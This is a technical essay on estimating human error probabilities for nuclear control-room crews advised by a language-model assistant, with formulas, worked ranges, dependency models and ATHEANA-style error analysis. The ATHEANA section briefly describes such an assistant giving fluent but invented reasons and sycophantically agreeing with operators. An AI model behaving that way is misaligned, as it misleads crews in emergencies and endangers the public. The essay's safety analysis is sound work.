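Engineers argued in the early 1990s about whether the failure of a computer program could have a probability. Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program doesn't wear out. It contains its faults from the beginning, and in that sense it is either correct or incorrect. But the inputs from its surroundings vary, so its errors appear at random. The same reasoning applies to a crew with an unchanging assistant, because the emergencies and questions still vary.

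Butler and Finelli objected to very small numbers. A system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for about ten billion hours between failures. With ten copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure would be about 114,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim scientifically are "relatively modest". He and Lorenzo Strigini illustrated this in 1993 with a system that has run for a long period without failure. With no other evidence, its chance of getting through another period of the same length is only about one half.

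Estimating an HEP between 0.1 and 0.01 for an advised crew takes tens or hundreds of trials, so the argument about one-in-a-billion probabilities does not rule it out. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that quantifying software reliability is useful and possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all cases.

Nuclear risk analysts mostly favour using numbers. In 2009, experts at a workshop organised by Brookhaven National Laboratory agreed that software failures can be given probabilities and included in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment*, describe one method that derives a program's failure probability from its developers' human error probabilities and the quality of their reviews, and another for control systems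 that include machine learning. They caution that their results rest on limited design and test information and do not fully represent any specific system. Their work shows that analysts can produce such numbers, but not that the numbers are accurate.

Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their one-in-a-billion target would fall to 16 days. An assistant for emergencies is fairly similar, since engineers could put thousands of questions to it overnight. Someone would still have to judge the answers, which takes much longer for free text than for a number. Tests that include the crew can't be sped up either, because a simulated emergency has to last as long as a real one.

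The comparison is weakest for new versions. Software engineers tried to predict a new version's failure rate from those of earlier versions, using reliability growth models. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six versions as programmers removed faults. The model predicted 0.000063 for the next version, about a twelfth of the last measured value. Butler and Finelli thought such models were far too slow for life-critical software. Language models present a more basic difficulty. An update may change the answers to every question and make some of them worse, so there is no reason to expect failure rates to fall steadily.

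Conventional software also usually gives the same output for the same inputs and internal state, whereas a language model may change its wording or its conclusion. And a crew keeps learning after the software has stopped changing, so its reliance on the advice can drift, and the failure probability can vary with time. Butler and Finelli mention in a footnote that such a probability requires even more testing, because the tester has to estimate it at each time of interest.

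### Keeping an estimate current

A plant can freeze the model version by running it on its own servers, or by renting a dated version for as long as the supplier offers it. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date, but its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* limits organisations that use older models in ChatGPT to a transition period. The plant must also freeze the instructions, retrieval software and settings, or the advice can change even though the model has not. The document store must stay current, because an assistant with a frozen store would keep recommending the old steps after engineers replaced a pump and revised its procedure. Freezing the version also does not prevent changes in the crew's reliance on the assistant or in the plant itself.

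The plant can instead retest after each change. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the results before switching. Such a comparison can justify pooling data from the two versions. Suppose engineers give both versions the same 500 simulated consultations, including follow-up questions, and find no difference that would matter to a crew. By the 3/n rule, such differences occur in at most 0.6% of these consultations, with 95% confidence. If the crew responds only to the advice, its HEP can't have changed by more than 0.006, and the old simulator sessions remain good evidence for an HEP near 0.1.

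The argument holds only if the consultations resemble real emergencies and someone judges correctly which differences matter. A change of tone might make a wrong answer more persuasive without changing the diagnosis, and only new sessions with crews would show that effect. The plant will also miss any change the supplier makes without notice unless it retests on a schedule.

An expiry date deals with changes that nobody has noticed. The analyst could state that an HEP lapses after 12 months, or sooner if the model, the instructions or a relevant procedure changes. American operators already requalify at least every two years, and the simulator sessions could supply new data on their reliance on the model. But two years would be too long for the estimate to stay valid if the model changed as often as those in ChatGPT. Whatever the interval, an expiry date does not protect against a decline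 that begins the day after a review.

Monitoring can shorten that delay. Engineers can grade a random sample of the assistant's answers each month and record how often staff open the cited documents or reject the advice. If staff open the sources half as often as they did at the time of the simulator sessions, the HEP needs review even if the assistant hasn't changed. But nearly all of this information comes from ordinary work, and an operator who checks every source on a quiet afternoon may not do so with an alarm sounding. Real tube ruptures are too rare to monitor, so the plant can observe how crews use the assistant in one only by putting them in the simulator again, with some wrong answers among the right ones.

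## Bounded estimates in a probabilistic risk assessment

A plant that cannot keep its estimate of the advised crew's human error probability (HEP) up to date still has to run its risk model, and the calculation requires a value for the HEP. The case for using a bounded estimate starts from this requirement.

### What a missing number amounts to

An analyst who removes the fork from the event tree assumes that the crew never fails (an HEP of 0). One who gives the crew no credit assumes that it always fails (an HEP of 1). One who keeps the value from before the assistant was introduced assumes that the assistant makes no difference. Plants will probably make this last assumption by default, because the old value is already in the model. For the tube rupture, the HEP would then stay at 0.1 regardless of the quality of the advice.

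In 2005 the NRC published good practices for human reliability analysis. The document warns that overlooking a crew action can leave the model incomplete and mislead its users about which parts of the plant matter most. It also describes errors of commission as generally beyond the practice of the time. A model without them assigns zero probability to an assistant persuading the crew to stop the injection pumps too early. The NRC also advises analysts not to count on actions for which the crew has neither a procedure nor training, except with special justification. Omitting the assistant's bad advice therefore makes the plant look safer than it is, while omitting its improvised good advice does not.

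American analysts follow a joint standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The latest edition named by ANS (2024) appeared in March 2024 and covers the core damage frequency of reactors at power. According to the NRC's summary of an earlier edition, analysts must estimate HEPs by a well-defined and consistent process that includes diagnosis, conditions, dependency and uncertainty. They must also compare the HEPs in a model with each other to check whether they look reasonable. An HEP for an advised crew would therefore have to look reasonable next to the HEPs for tasks without an assistant.

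Bye expects probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to remain necessary whatever technology a plant installs, and also argues that an AI system can be acceptable without being reliable if the safety claim rests on conventional systems alongside it. This argument works better for a controller that a separate shutdown system can override than for advice, because the crew who must catch a wrong answer have just read it and may be influenced by it.

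The argument from necessity shows only that the model needs a value, which analysts can supply whether or not they know the right one. A bound is worth having only if it rests on some evidence and affects some decision.

### One in a million

The evidence needed depends on how low the human error probability (HEP) has to be. Bye contrasts 94% correct answers with a failure rate near one in a million. He gives no unit for that rate, but it is not a realistic target for a single crew action. The NRC expects most HEPs for actions after an initiating event to lie between 0.1 and 0.0001.

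*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) gives seven examples from a pressurised water reactor, all of them actions that protect the seals of the pumps that circulate the reactor's cooling water. The lowest human error probability is 0.00057, for stopping the pumps when the crew has 30 minutes. The highest is 0.035, for three actions with a ten-minute limit.

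Analysts rarely assign a probability as low as one in a million, even to several human failures combined. The NRC suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not go below about one in 100,000, because events that analysts usually ignore, such as an operator's heart attack, could make every action fail at once.

Suppose that 94% of the assistant's answers are correct, and that the crew follows half of the wrong ones and fails each time. Wrong advice then contributes 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03 to the HEP. That is large but not absurd for a ten-minute action with an HEP of 0.035, but it is more than fifty times the whole HEP for the 30-minute action. The same assistant could therefore be tolerable at one branch point of the event tree and unacceptable at another.

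### Four paths through the advice

The calculation above leaves out crews that fail for other reasons. *PSA Integration*, a page of the working wiki on nuclear AI, proposes a fuller tree that forks on whether the advice is right and whether the operator follows it. The page labels following right advice and overriding wrong advice as successful, but the crew can still fail on either path. A supervisor who correctly distrusts the assistant may not know which steam generator is leaking, and one who gets right advice may act on it too late.

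A better formula assigns separate probabilities to these failures. Let a be the chance that the advice is wrong, f the chance that the crew follows wrong advice, r the chance that the crew errs after rejecting wrong advice, and o the chance that the crew errs despite correct advice.

| Advice | Crew | Probability of the path | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Follows | a × f | 1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | a × (1 − f) | r |
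| Right | Follows or rejects | 1 − a | o |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives

HEP = a[f + (1 − f)r] + (1 − a)o.

The 1 in the first row is pessimistic, since a crew that starts by isolating the wrong steam generator may notice in time. The value of o has to include crews that reject right advice as well as crews that accept it and then make a mistake carrying it out. All four values are for one defined failure and one kind of emergency, so whatever remains of the objection from openness also applies to the formula. The formula holds only if every crew consults the assistant. If only a share c of crews do, the analyst multiplies the formula by c and adds (1 − c) times the HEP of the crews that don't.

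This calculation has a precedent in the NRC's guidance. In one example, a crew performs much worse when many irrelevant alarms are sounding, which happens about half the time. The risk model doesn't represent those alarms, so the analyst estimates one HEP with the alarms and one without, then averages the two. An analyst can average the HEPs for right and wrong advice in the same way, with weights of 1 − a and a, but those weights are difficult to find.

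### A worked range

Take a diagnosis with an unassisted baseline of 0.05, which is the SPAR-H value for a highly complex fault when all other conditions are ordinary. Suppose that the analyst can defend only ranges for the assistant, and that for now r is 0. These are invented values:

- the advice is wrong in 1% to 10% of such emergencies (a from 0.01 to 0.1);
- the crew follows 30% to 90% of the wrong advice (f from 0.3 to 0.9);
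- the crew fails in 0.5% to 5% of cases despite right advice (o from 0.005 to 0.05).

Within these ranges the HEP rises whenever any of the three rises, so its limits come from the lowest and the highest values:

0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.008,

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135.

The baseline of 0.05 lies inside this range, so the analyst can't tell whether the crew is better off with the assistant. The assistant might cut the HEP to a sixth of the baseline or nearly triple it.

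The range may still help analysts judge whether an accident sequence meets the plant's limit. Suppose the other factors in the sequence multiply to 0.0001 a year and the limit is 0.00001 a year. The HEP must then stay below 0.1. The pessimistic end of the range is slightly above that, so analysts could usefully ask which improvement would lower it.

| Pessimistic values | Upper end of the HEP |
|---|---|
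| As above: a = 0.1, f = 0.9, o = 0.05, r = 0 | 0.135 |
| Half as much wrong advice (a = 0.05) | 0.093 |
| Half as many failures despite right advice (o = 0.025) | 0.113 |
| Crew follows at most half of the wrong advice (f = 0.5) | 0.095 |
| The same, with r = 0.1 | 0.100 |
| The same, with r = 0.7 | 0.130 |

A plant might try to cap f at 0.5 by requiring a second operator to confirm the diagnosis from the instruments before anyone acts. That brings the upper end to 0.095, just inside the limit. But if r, the chance that a crew fails after rejecting wrong advice, is 0.1, there is no margin left. r could be much higher, since the Spanish family doctors were wrong in 70% of the cases the assistant got wrong, even when they couldn't see its suggestion. With r at 0.7, the second operator would achieve almost nothing. Teaching crews to distrust the assistant helps only if they have another way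 to find the right answer.

The table also shows why the benefit stayed undecided. The pessimistic value of o is 0.05, the same as the baseline, so it allows for right advice that does no good at all. No limit on wrong advice can then prove a benefit. Suppose instead that simulator sessions showed o to be at most 0.02 and f at most 0.5, with r still 0. The assistant would break even with the baseline b when

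a = (b − o)/(f − o) = (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.5 − 0.02) = 0.0625.

An assistant that was right 94% of the time would then leave this crew very slightly better off, a considerably better result than Bye's contrast suggests.

### Intervals without a best guess

An analyst who wants to replace the range of 0.008 to 0.135 with an average has to assume how likely the values of a, f and o are within their ranges, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If the three are independent and every value in each range is equally likely, the mean HEP is 0.059 and the assistant looks harmful. If the analyst instead spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a value between 0.01 and 0.02 is as likely as one between 0.02 and 0.04, the mean is 0.040 and the assistant looks helpful. Both assumptions are common ways to express ignorance, so the same evidence can lead to either conclusion.

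Imprecise probability avoids this by leaving the interval as it is. The statistician Peter Walley set out the best-known theory in 1991, in which an analyst may hold a lower and an upper probability without choosing a value between them. If a ticket pays one dollar when the crew fails, an analyst with the interval above would buy it for up to 0.8 cents, sell it for 13.5 cents or more, and decline to trade at any price in between. Someone with a single probability would have one price for both buying and selling. Unlike a mean of 0.059, the gap between the analyst's two prices shows how little the analyst knows.

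Multiplying both ends of the interval by 0.0001 carries it through the event tree and gives a sequence frequency between 0.0000008 and 0.0000135 a year. If the whole interval lies below the plant's limit, the plant accepts the risk, and if it lies above, the plant must change something. When the limit falls inside the interval, as it does here, the theory alone doesn't determine the decision. The plant can use the pessimistic end, collect more data or restrict the assistant.

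Existing practice only partly allows for bounded estimates. The NRC asks for a mean value for each HEP, except those set deliberately high, and an assessment of its uncertainty. It allows analysts to assess that uncertainty by running the whole model with extreme values of the HEP, which is close to what an interval requires. It also accepts an argument in words that changing the HEP would hardly affect the decision. An analyst could therefore report the interval under the present guidance, but would still have to supply a mean and should say where that mean came from.

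### Screening values and limits on credit

Often the analyst needs only a screening value rather than a worked range. This is a deliberately high HEP, entered first to find out whether the event matters enough to study. The NRC recommends at least 0.1 for a single action after an initiating event, and at least 0.05 for several actions in the same sequence taken together. The value must also be at least as high as the highest HEP that a detailed analysis might give. For the advised crew above, 0.1 would be too low, because the detailed range reaches 0.135. The NRC notes that analysts also use 0.5, which would be safer.

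Suppose the other factors in a sequence multiply to 0.000001 a year. With an HEP of 0.5, the frequency is 0.0000005 a year, a twentieth of the limit of 0.00001. The frequency would stay within the limit even if the crew always failed, so the analyst does not need to know how accurate the assistant is or how much the crew trusts it. In the earlier sequence, where the other factors multiply to 0.0001, a screening value of 0.5 gives five times the limit, and only a detailed estimate could show that the true figure is acceptable.

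For mistakes made before an accident, such as a wrongly set valve, the NRC's minimum screening values are lower, at 0.01 for one action and 0.005 for several together. Advice at an engineer's desk might lead to latent failures of this kind. The NRC tells analysts that, in general, they should not screen out an action that affects several redundant pieces of equipment at once. This warning is more important when people use an assistant. Three technicians who calibrate three pumps on different days may make different mistakes, but if all three ask the same assistant, they may get the same wrong setting.

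The chemical industry uses a simpler method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each independent safeguard, usually in powers of ten, and compares the result with a tolerable frequency. Analysts commonly claim a failure probability no lower than 0.1 for an operator who must respond to an alarm. Lower values require more time for the operator to respond and stronger justification. Under such a cap, a plant could not justify removing another safeguard by arguing that a new language-model assistant had reduced its operators' failure rate to one in a hundred.

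A credit cap limits the benefit a plant can claim for the assistant, but it doesn't account for harm the assistant may cause. The plant can't claim an HEP below 0.1, but the true value may be higher. In the worked range it could be 0.135, in which case an analyst who entered 0.1 because the rule allowed it would be too optimistic. LOPA also requires independence, so an operator's response counts as a separate safeguard only if it doesn't share essential parts with another one. If a faulty level gauge feeds both the alarm and the assistant, the two can't count as separate sources of warning.

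### Why the crew and the assistant fail together

The assistant's error rate can be multiplied by the crew's, as if the assistant were a second opinion, only if their errors are independent and the crew always recognises which of the two is correct. If the assistant is wrong in 10% of cases and the crew alone in 5%, multiplying gives a combined error rate of 0.5%. In the worked range, wrong advice that the crew follows can by itself contribute 9%, which is 18 times as much.

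The crew's and the assistant's errors are likely to coincide because both rely on the same instruments, so one false reading can mislead both. The crew's question also influences the assistant's answer, which then influences the crew, as intended. *PSA Integration* describes the pair as neither independent nor fully dependent, because an operator can still overrule the advice from independent knowledge, and expresses doubt that existing methods handle this partial dependence well.

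SPAR-H uses five levels of dependency between human failures, taken from THERP, including three between zero and complete dependency. Each level gives the probability of a second failure after a first. If the second failure has probability p on its own, its probability after a first failure is p for zero dependency, (1 + 19p)/20 for low, (1 + 6p)/7 for moderate, (1 + p)/2 for high, and 1 for complete. With p at 0.05, the five values are 0.05, 0.10, 0.19, 0.53 and 1.

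These levels are a poor substitute for f. None of them gives a value between 0.19 and 0.53, where a realistic value could easily lie. They can only raise the probability of failure, whereas correct advice should lower it. The analyst chooses a level by asking whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close together in time and place, and whether the crew receives additional cues. An answer from the assistant looks like an additional cue, which would favour a lower level, even when the answer only repeats the faulty gauge's reading. *Report 5*, a summary on the same wiki, adds that SPAR-H would need a new structure to combine an earlier action, the assistant's recommendation and the crew's response.

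A causal model suits the problem better than preset dependency levels. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, criticise these levels for adjusting the HEPs afterwards without representing why two failures are connected. They distinguish two kinds of connection. Two actions may share a cause, such as a confusing procedure, so failure in the first is evidence of trouble for the second, or the first failure may itself make conditions worse, for example by using up time. The NRC's newer dependency model is likewise based on how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions.

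For an assistant, the shared cause could be a mistaken picture of the plant that persists through the conversation. Suppose that this happens in 10% of emergencies, and that the crew must perform two actions. If the picture is mistaken, each action fails with probability 0.5, and otherwise with probability 0.02. Each action then has an HEP of

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.068.

Treating the two as independent gives 0.068 × 0.068 = 0.0046 for a double failure. The correct calculation keeps the shared cause together:

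0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.025.

If the first action has failed, the probability that the second will fail rises from 0.068 to 0.37, more than five times as high. If the first has succeeded, it falls to 0.046. In the case study by Cheng and colleagues, about operators who open relief valves by hand after a total loss of power, a later task also has a lower HEP once an earlier one has gone well. SPAR-H's levels have no equivalent for this reduction.

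Thornsbury and colleagues offer a way to include such a cause in a full-scale risk model. Older methods search the model's results for combinations of human failures and can find tens of thousands of them. The new method, which EPRI published in 2025, groups the actions that could all fail because of one misunderstanding and adds a single event that makes them fail together. The analyst must be able to explain plausibly how this would happen. For the seven actions that protect the pump seals, the explanation is that the crew concentrates on the wrong problem.

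The method recommends 0.0005 for this failure when the crew has less than an hour, and a tenth of that when it has longer, because fresh staff will then arrive and may see the mistake. Both values would need revision for an advised crew. Even at the optimistic end of the worked range, where 1% of the advice is wrong and the crew follows 30% of that wrong advice, the assistant would mislead the crew with probability 0.003, six times the recommended value. The reduction for fresh staff also assumes that they form their own view, but they may start by reading the crew's conversation with the assistant. A peer review in April 2026 found no fundamental flaw in the method but asked for better documentation of its technical basis, so applying it to an assistant would be a new use of a method that is itself fairly new.

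### Three objections to bounds

Critics can reply that an upper limit of 0.9 for f, or 0.1 for a, is just a guess, and that calling it a limit makes it sound more reliable than it is. The history of the minimum probability assigned to combined human failures partly supports them. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, trace this minimum to the NRC's suggestion of 0.00001. They think the NRC may have meant the value to prompt analysts to check for connections they had missed, but many analysts read it as an absolute limit, and some later guidance relaxed it to 0.000001. There was no consensus on how to set or use such values. A convenient bound for an assistant could become a convention in the same way, and a plant might still be using it three model versions later.

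The remedy is to state each bound with a result that would refute it. If an analyst claims that crews follow at most half of the wrong advice, 15 acceptances in 20 independent simulator sessions with planted errors would refute the claim, because 15 or more acceptances would have a probability of about 2% even if the true rate were one half. Without such a test, a bound is no better founded than a best guess, though it can still be useful for screening, where an HEP of 1 needs no evidence.

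The second objection is that honest bounds are too wide to support any decision. The worked range spans a factor of 17, but the NRC describes a factor of 10 to 100 or more between the lower and upper values of an HEP as typical, so PRA already has to work with such uncertainty. Whether the range is narrow enough depends on where the limit falls. With a limit of 0.00001 a year, the worked range is decisive if the other factors multiply to less than about 0.00007 a year, because even the pessimistic HEP is then acceptable, or to more than about 0.0013 a year, because even the optimistic HEP is then too high. Between these values the objection holds, and the plant needs better evidence or a safer design. The objection holds more often when the question is whether the assistant is an improvement, because the baseline is likely to fall inside any wide range.

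Finally, a bound that is pessimistic in one accident may be optimistic in another. For example, an assistant may be too ready to recommend stopping the injection pumps, which does little harm late in a tube rupture but can be disastrous in a pipe break. If the advice is wrong in 1% of tube ruptures and 9% of pipe breaks, and the two are equally common in the test set, the average is 5%. With f at 0.9 and o at 0.02, this average gives an HEP of 0.064 for both accidents, while the separate rates give 0.029 for tube ruptures and 0.099 for pipe breaks. The analyst has to set a separate bound for each kind of accident, even though this leaves fewer test cases for each.

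Pessimism also distorts comparisons between accidents. The NRC warns that high values left permanently in a model can draw attention to the wrong human actions and equipment. Suppose the advised crew's sequence has a true frequency of 0.000003 a year and a sequence involving a faulty valve has a true frequency of 0.000005. If the analyst uses the pessimistic HEP of 0.135, the first becomes 0.0000135 and ranks first, and the plant may spend its money on the terminal when it should have replaced the valve. Presley and colleagues describe a related problem with floors. If one heart attack could defeat two combinations of actions, and the analyst gives each combination a floor of 0.00001, the model adds the two floors and counts the heart attack twice.

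Even for a single sequence, a high HEP is not always the cautious choice. When a plant is deciding whether to allow the assistant at all, a high value favors rejecting it, which makes error more likely if the assistant would have helped. Suppose the true HEP is 0.03 with the assistant and 0.05 without it. If the plant rejects the assistant because the HEP might be 0.135, the sequence will be two-thirds more frequent than it would have been with the assistant. For this decision, the analyst should report both ends of the range.

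## Qualitative analysis as an alternative

Even if a human error probability (HEP) is meaningless for a crew advised by a language model, analysts can still ask how the crew might go wrong and what would prevent it. In qualitative human reliability analysis (HRA), they list possible errors and ways to prevent them instead of estimating a probability, but it is hard to know how much plant managers can decide from such a list.

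### From site hazards to safeguards

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises that a qualitative approach is enough for most industries, and that a quantitative one may be appropriate for some industries with major hazards. The effort should be in proportion to the hazard. A nuclear plant has a major hazard, but because HSE says only that quantification "may be appropriate", people can still disagree about which of the plant's tasks need a numerical estimate.

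HSE's *Human errors* (2024) recommends a seven-step approach that many organisations have found useful. In outline, the analysts

1. consider the main hazards of the site;
2. identify the manual activities that affect them;
3. set out the key steps of each activity;
4. identify the possible human failures at each step;
5. identify the conditions that make those failures more likely;
6. choose measures to prevent the failures;
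7. plan how people will recover from the failures that still happen.

Engineers often call this safety-critical task analysis. It takes time, so analysts have to choose which tasks to analyze. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore regulator, says in *Critical task analysis* (2026) that they should mainly target tasks that are part of the controls critical for preventing or limiting an accident. By that rule, they would analyze the task of asking an assistant for the pressure at which a relief valve should open, but not that of asking for a pump's history.

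HSE suggests that analysts walk and talk through the task with the workforce, in the place where they do it. This is especially useful for an advised crew, because the written procedure probably doesn't mention the terminal. An analyst in the simulator would see who types the question, whether the others stop watching the panels while they wait, and whether the supervisor reads out the whole answer or only its first line.

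For the sixth step, HSE wants plants to design out the failure where they can, and warns that procedures and training are unlikely to be enough. An instruction to check every answer against the instruments would therefore be a weak safeguard on its own.

The steps apply equally to work outside the control room. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Inspecting Human Factors at COMAH Establishments* (2016), a guide for inspectors of British sites with major chemical hazards, covers maintenance in detail because maintenance can cause latent failures. It lists the usability of decision aids and diagnostic tools among the conditions a site should examine. A language-model assistant at an engineer's desk is such a tool, so the analyst can assess it under that heading without having to find a multiplier, as a user of SPAR-H would.

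### Situations that make a wrong action look right

The ATHEANA method has a more elaborate search. According to the NRC's 2007 *ATHEANA User's Guide*, when trained staff with detailed procedures cause serious accidents, it is usually because the situation is unfamiliar and their training and procedures don't fit it, and seldom because they skipped a step or overlooked a gauge. At Three Mile Island, the American plant whose core partly melted in 1979, a relief valve had stuck partly open and the backup feedwater was unavailable for a time. The crew concluded from the readings that the reactor's cooling system was full, so they stopped the safety injection, and they persisted even as other signs grew worse.

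An error-forcing context is a combination of plant conditions and performance shaping factors that makes an unsafe action more likely, often because the action looks right. To find one, analysts first describe how the accident unfolds in the risk model and identify any weak points in the procedure, the training or the crew's habits. Then they ask how events could unfold differently in ways that expose those weak points, using a list of guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "late", "slower", "part of", "as well as", "reversed" and "repeated". They also consider how crews differ.

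In one of the NRC's illustrations, an operator has 30 minutes to close a valve by hand on the roof of the turbine building. The analysts use "as well as" to add snow or ice, which they expect for about a quarter of the year. They also know that about a fifth of the crews wait for the relevant procedure step before sending anyone, which can use up 10 to 15 of the 30 minutes. Neither condition is unusual, but an operator who sets out late and then has to cross an icy roof may not get there in time.

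The search can produce far too many variations, so the analysts merge similar ones and keep those that are reasonably likely, put the most pressure on the crew and offer little chance of recovery. To judge the chance of recovery, they ask which action would fix the problem, how much time is left to take it, what would alert the crew, and whether it needs extra people or tools. The NRC warns them against optimism about recovery because first impressions are hard to change and a busy crew may miss a new cue.

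*ATHEANA*, a page of the working wiki on nuclear AI, describes wrong advice from an AI system as a new category of error-forcing context. The advice sounds authoritative, and the reasons given for it may be fluent but invented. The assistant may also be sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the operator already believes. The page offers no measurements, but the Spanish doctors' higher error rate after wrong suggestions is consistent with its claim. "New category" is probably too strong. The NRC's own list of troublesome situations includes misleading information and the "garden path", in which strong early evidence suggests a simple but wrong explanation, and an assistant can supply both.

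### The tube rupture again

Some of the guide words suggest variations on the earlier example, in which steam generator B has the ruptured tube. "No" could mean that B's radiation monitor gives no reading. "Slower" could mean a small leak, so that B's level rises slowly enough to look like gauge drift. "As well as" could mean a second fault, perhaps a leaking feed valve that raises the level in A too.

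The first and last of these are worse together than either is alone. In one of the invented cases below, the assistant has the same data as the crew and wrongly answers that the rupture is in A. A careful operator checks A's level, finds it rising, and becomes more confident in the wrong diagnosis. An instruction to verify the advice does harm here, because A's level would rise under either explanation.

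| Wrong advice | Why it would seem credible | Cue that contradicts it | How the crew could recover | Change that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The rupture is in A. Isolate A." | A's level is rising too, because a feed valve leaks | B's level keeps rising with its feed shut off | Isolate B, and bring A back if the cooldown needs it | The crew records its own diagnosis before consulting the assistant |
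| "This is a leak inside containment." | Pressure is falling, and the supervisor's question assumed such a leak | Pressure and radiation inside containment are normal | Return to the diagnostic steps of the procedure | The screen lists the readings that count against each diagnosis |
| "B's level gauge is reading high." | The same gauge drifted last year | B's other level gauges agree with it | Treat the level as real and isolate B | The screen shows duplicate gauges next to any doubt about one of them |
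| "Stop the injection pumps now." | Pressure is recovering, and the procedure has this action at a later step | The plant does not yet meet the procedure's conditions for stopping | Restart the pumps | The pump switch sounds a warning until the plant meets those conditions |
| "Wait for a water sample from B." | Sampling is careful and routine | B will fill before the laboratory reports | Isolate B on the readings available | A display shows the time left before B fills |

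The warning on the pump switch works regardless of how the assistant words its advice, and even if the crew came up with the idea themselves. Safeguards at the plant's controls therefore partly answer the objection from openness, because their designers don't have to predict any text. The safeguards still depend on instruments, so a false reading could prevent the warning and mislead the assistant.

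The recorded diagnosis is meant to give the crew its own view to compare with the answer. Stein recommends structured independent verification for reviewers of safety documents for similar reasons. His evidence suggests that forming a view first is only a partial defence. In the clinical studies he reviews, people who already had a correct answer changed it to a wrong one after automated guidance in 6% to 11% of cases.

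Recording a diagnosis could also backfire. An NRC advisory committee reviewing ATHEANA in 1999 cited the refusal to change an initial misdiagnosis despite contradictory evidence as an example of an error mechanism. A crew that has written "leak inside containment" may defend that diagnosis even when the assistant correctly disagrees. Requiring the crew to record a reading that would change their mind would help. The record could also become a formality. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors with automation, while merely complying with a procedure did not give the same protection.

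The readings listed on the screen are a kind of explanation, and explanations have a poor record. In a large experiment that Stein describes, a systematically biased AI system lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the system also gave explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the 2.2-point difference could have been due to chance. Evidence against a diagnosis may work better than reasons for it, but this would need to be tested with crews.

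### Guide words applied to the conversation

The NRC took the idea of guide words from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers use to find how a process could depart from its design. In a human-HAZOP, which the COMAH Competent Authority names as a recognised way to identify human failures, analysts apply guide words to the steps of a task. They use the words to vary what people do, rather than to vary the accident as in ATHEANA.

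In the step "the supervisor asks which steam generator is leaking and passes on the answer", "late" means that she asks only after the crew has isolated A. With "part of", she reads out "isolate B" but omits the condition that followed it. With "as well as", the assistant adds an action that nobody requested, and she passes it on with the answer. With "other than", she types A when she means B. With "repeated", she might reword her question until she gets the answer she expected.

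Several of these failures can happen even when every answer is correct for the question as typed, so a search for wrong advice would miss them. They also lead to different safeguards. For example, the software could keep the first answer on the screen beside the latest one so that the rest of the crew can see that the two disagree. However, a human-HAZOP of the conversation would probably not have found the leaking feed valve in A, because finding it depends on thinking about the plant.

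The work is tedious because ten steps and seven guide words make 70 questions, most with dull answers. A tired team may answer the last twenty without much thought.

### What the list cannot settle

A table of wrong advice and remedies doesn't give an overall estimate of risk. If a plant has a limit on core damage frequency, nobody can tell from the table whether the plant stays within that limit when a language model advises its crew.

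The table is also a weak guide to which row matters most. The NRC gives an example, with illustrative figures, of a crew that must start an emergency form of cooling after losing all feedwater. In ordinary conditions the HEP is 0.005. In one case in eight, irrelevant alarms coincide with an unusually methodical crew, and the HEP rises to 0.3. The unusual case therefore contributes 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.0375 to the overall HEP, more than seven times as much as the ordinary one. A qualitative list would include both cases without showing this difference, and a manager with money for one improvement could easily pick the wrong one.

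Safety engineers can rank measures without probabilities by using the hierarchy of control, which puts removing a hazard first, then engineered protection, then procedures and training. It favours the warning on the pump switch over the recorded diagnosis. But it ranks measures by type, regardless of which errors they prevent, and the warning does not help a crew that isolates the wrong steam generator.

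Qualitative methods also tend to rely on judgements of probability. ATHEANA's analysts discard variations that they consider too unlikely, which is a judgement of probability even without a figure. Someone who holds that no probability is meaningful for an advised crew can't consistently make that judgement about the advice. The COMAH Competent Authority comes closer to avoiding such judgements, since it tells sites to prioritise tasks by the extent of human involvement and the consequences of failure. But a mistake likely once a year then gets the same priority as an equally harmful one likely once a century.

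The evidence is mixed on whether two teams would produce the same list. In 1998 Neville Stanton and Sarah Stevenage taught novices a qualitative method called SHERPA and had them predict the errors people make with a vending machine. They concluded that the method was fairly easy to learn and gave reasonable predictions, but a vending machine is much simpler than a reactor. In 2009 Nada Shebl and colleagues reported that two teams at the same hospital had used failure mode and effects analysis, another structured team method, to analyse the same use of antibiotics. Fewer than one in five of the failures they found appeared on both lists. Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the disagreement between analysts that the Halden study found in HEPs.

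Some of this disagreement is about labels. HSE cautions that an error can be hard to place in a single category, since the same action may result from a slip or from a mistake in thinking. The label matters less here than in CREAM, where it changed the HEP by a factor of 20, but it may still lead to different remedies. For example, a better-designed switch prevents slips but does little for an operator who means to press the wrong one. The choice of method also adds variation. A review for HSE found 72 possible tools for human reliability analysis and judged 17 of them potentially useful for major hazards.

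Low overlap is also a sign that both lists are incomplete. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the same arithmetic works for errors. If two independent teams find n₁ and n₂ failures, of which m are common to both, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

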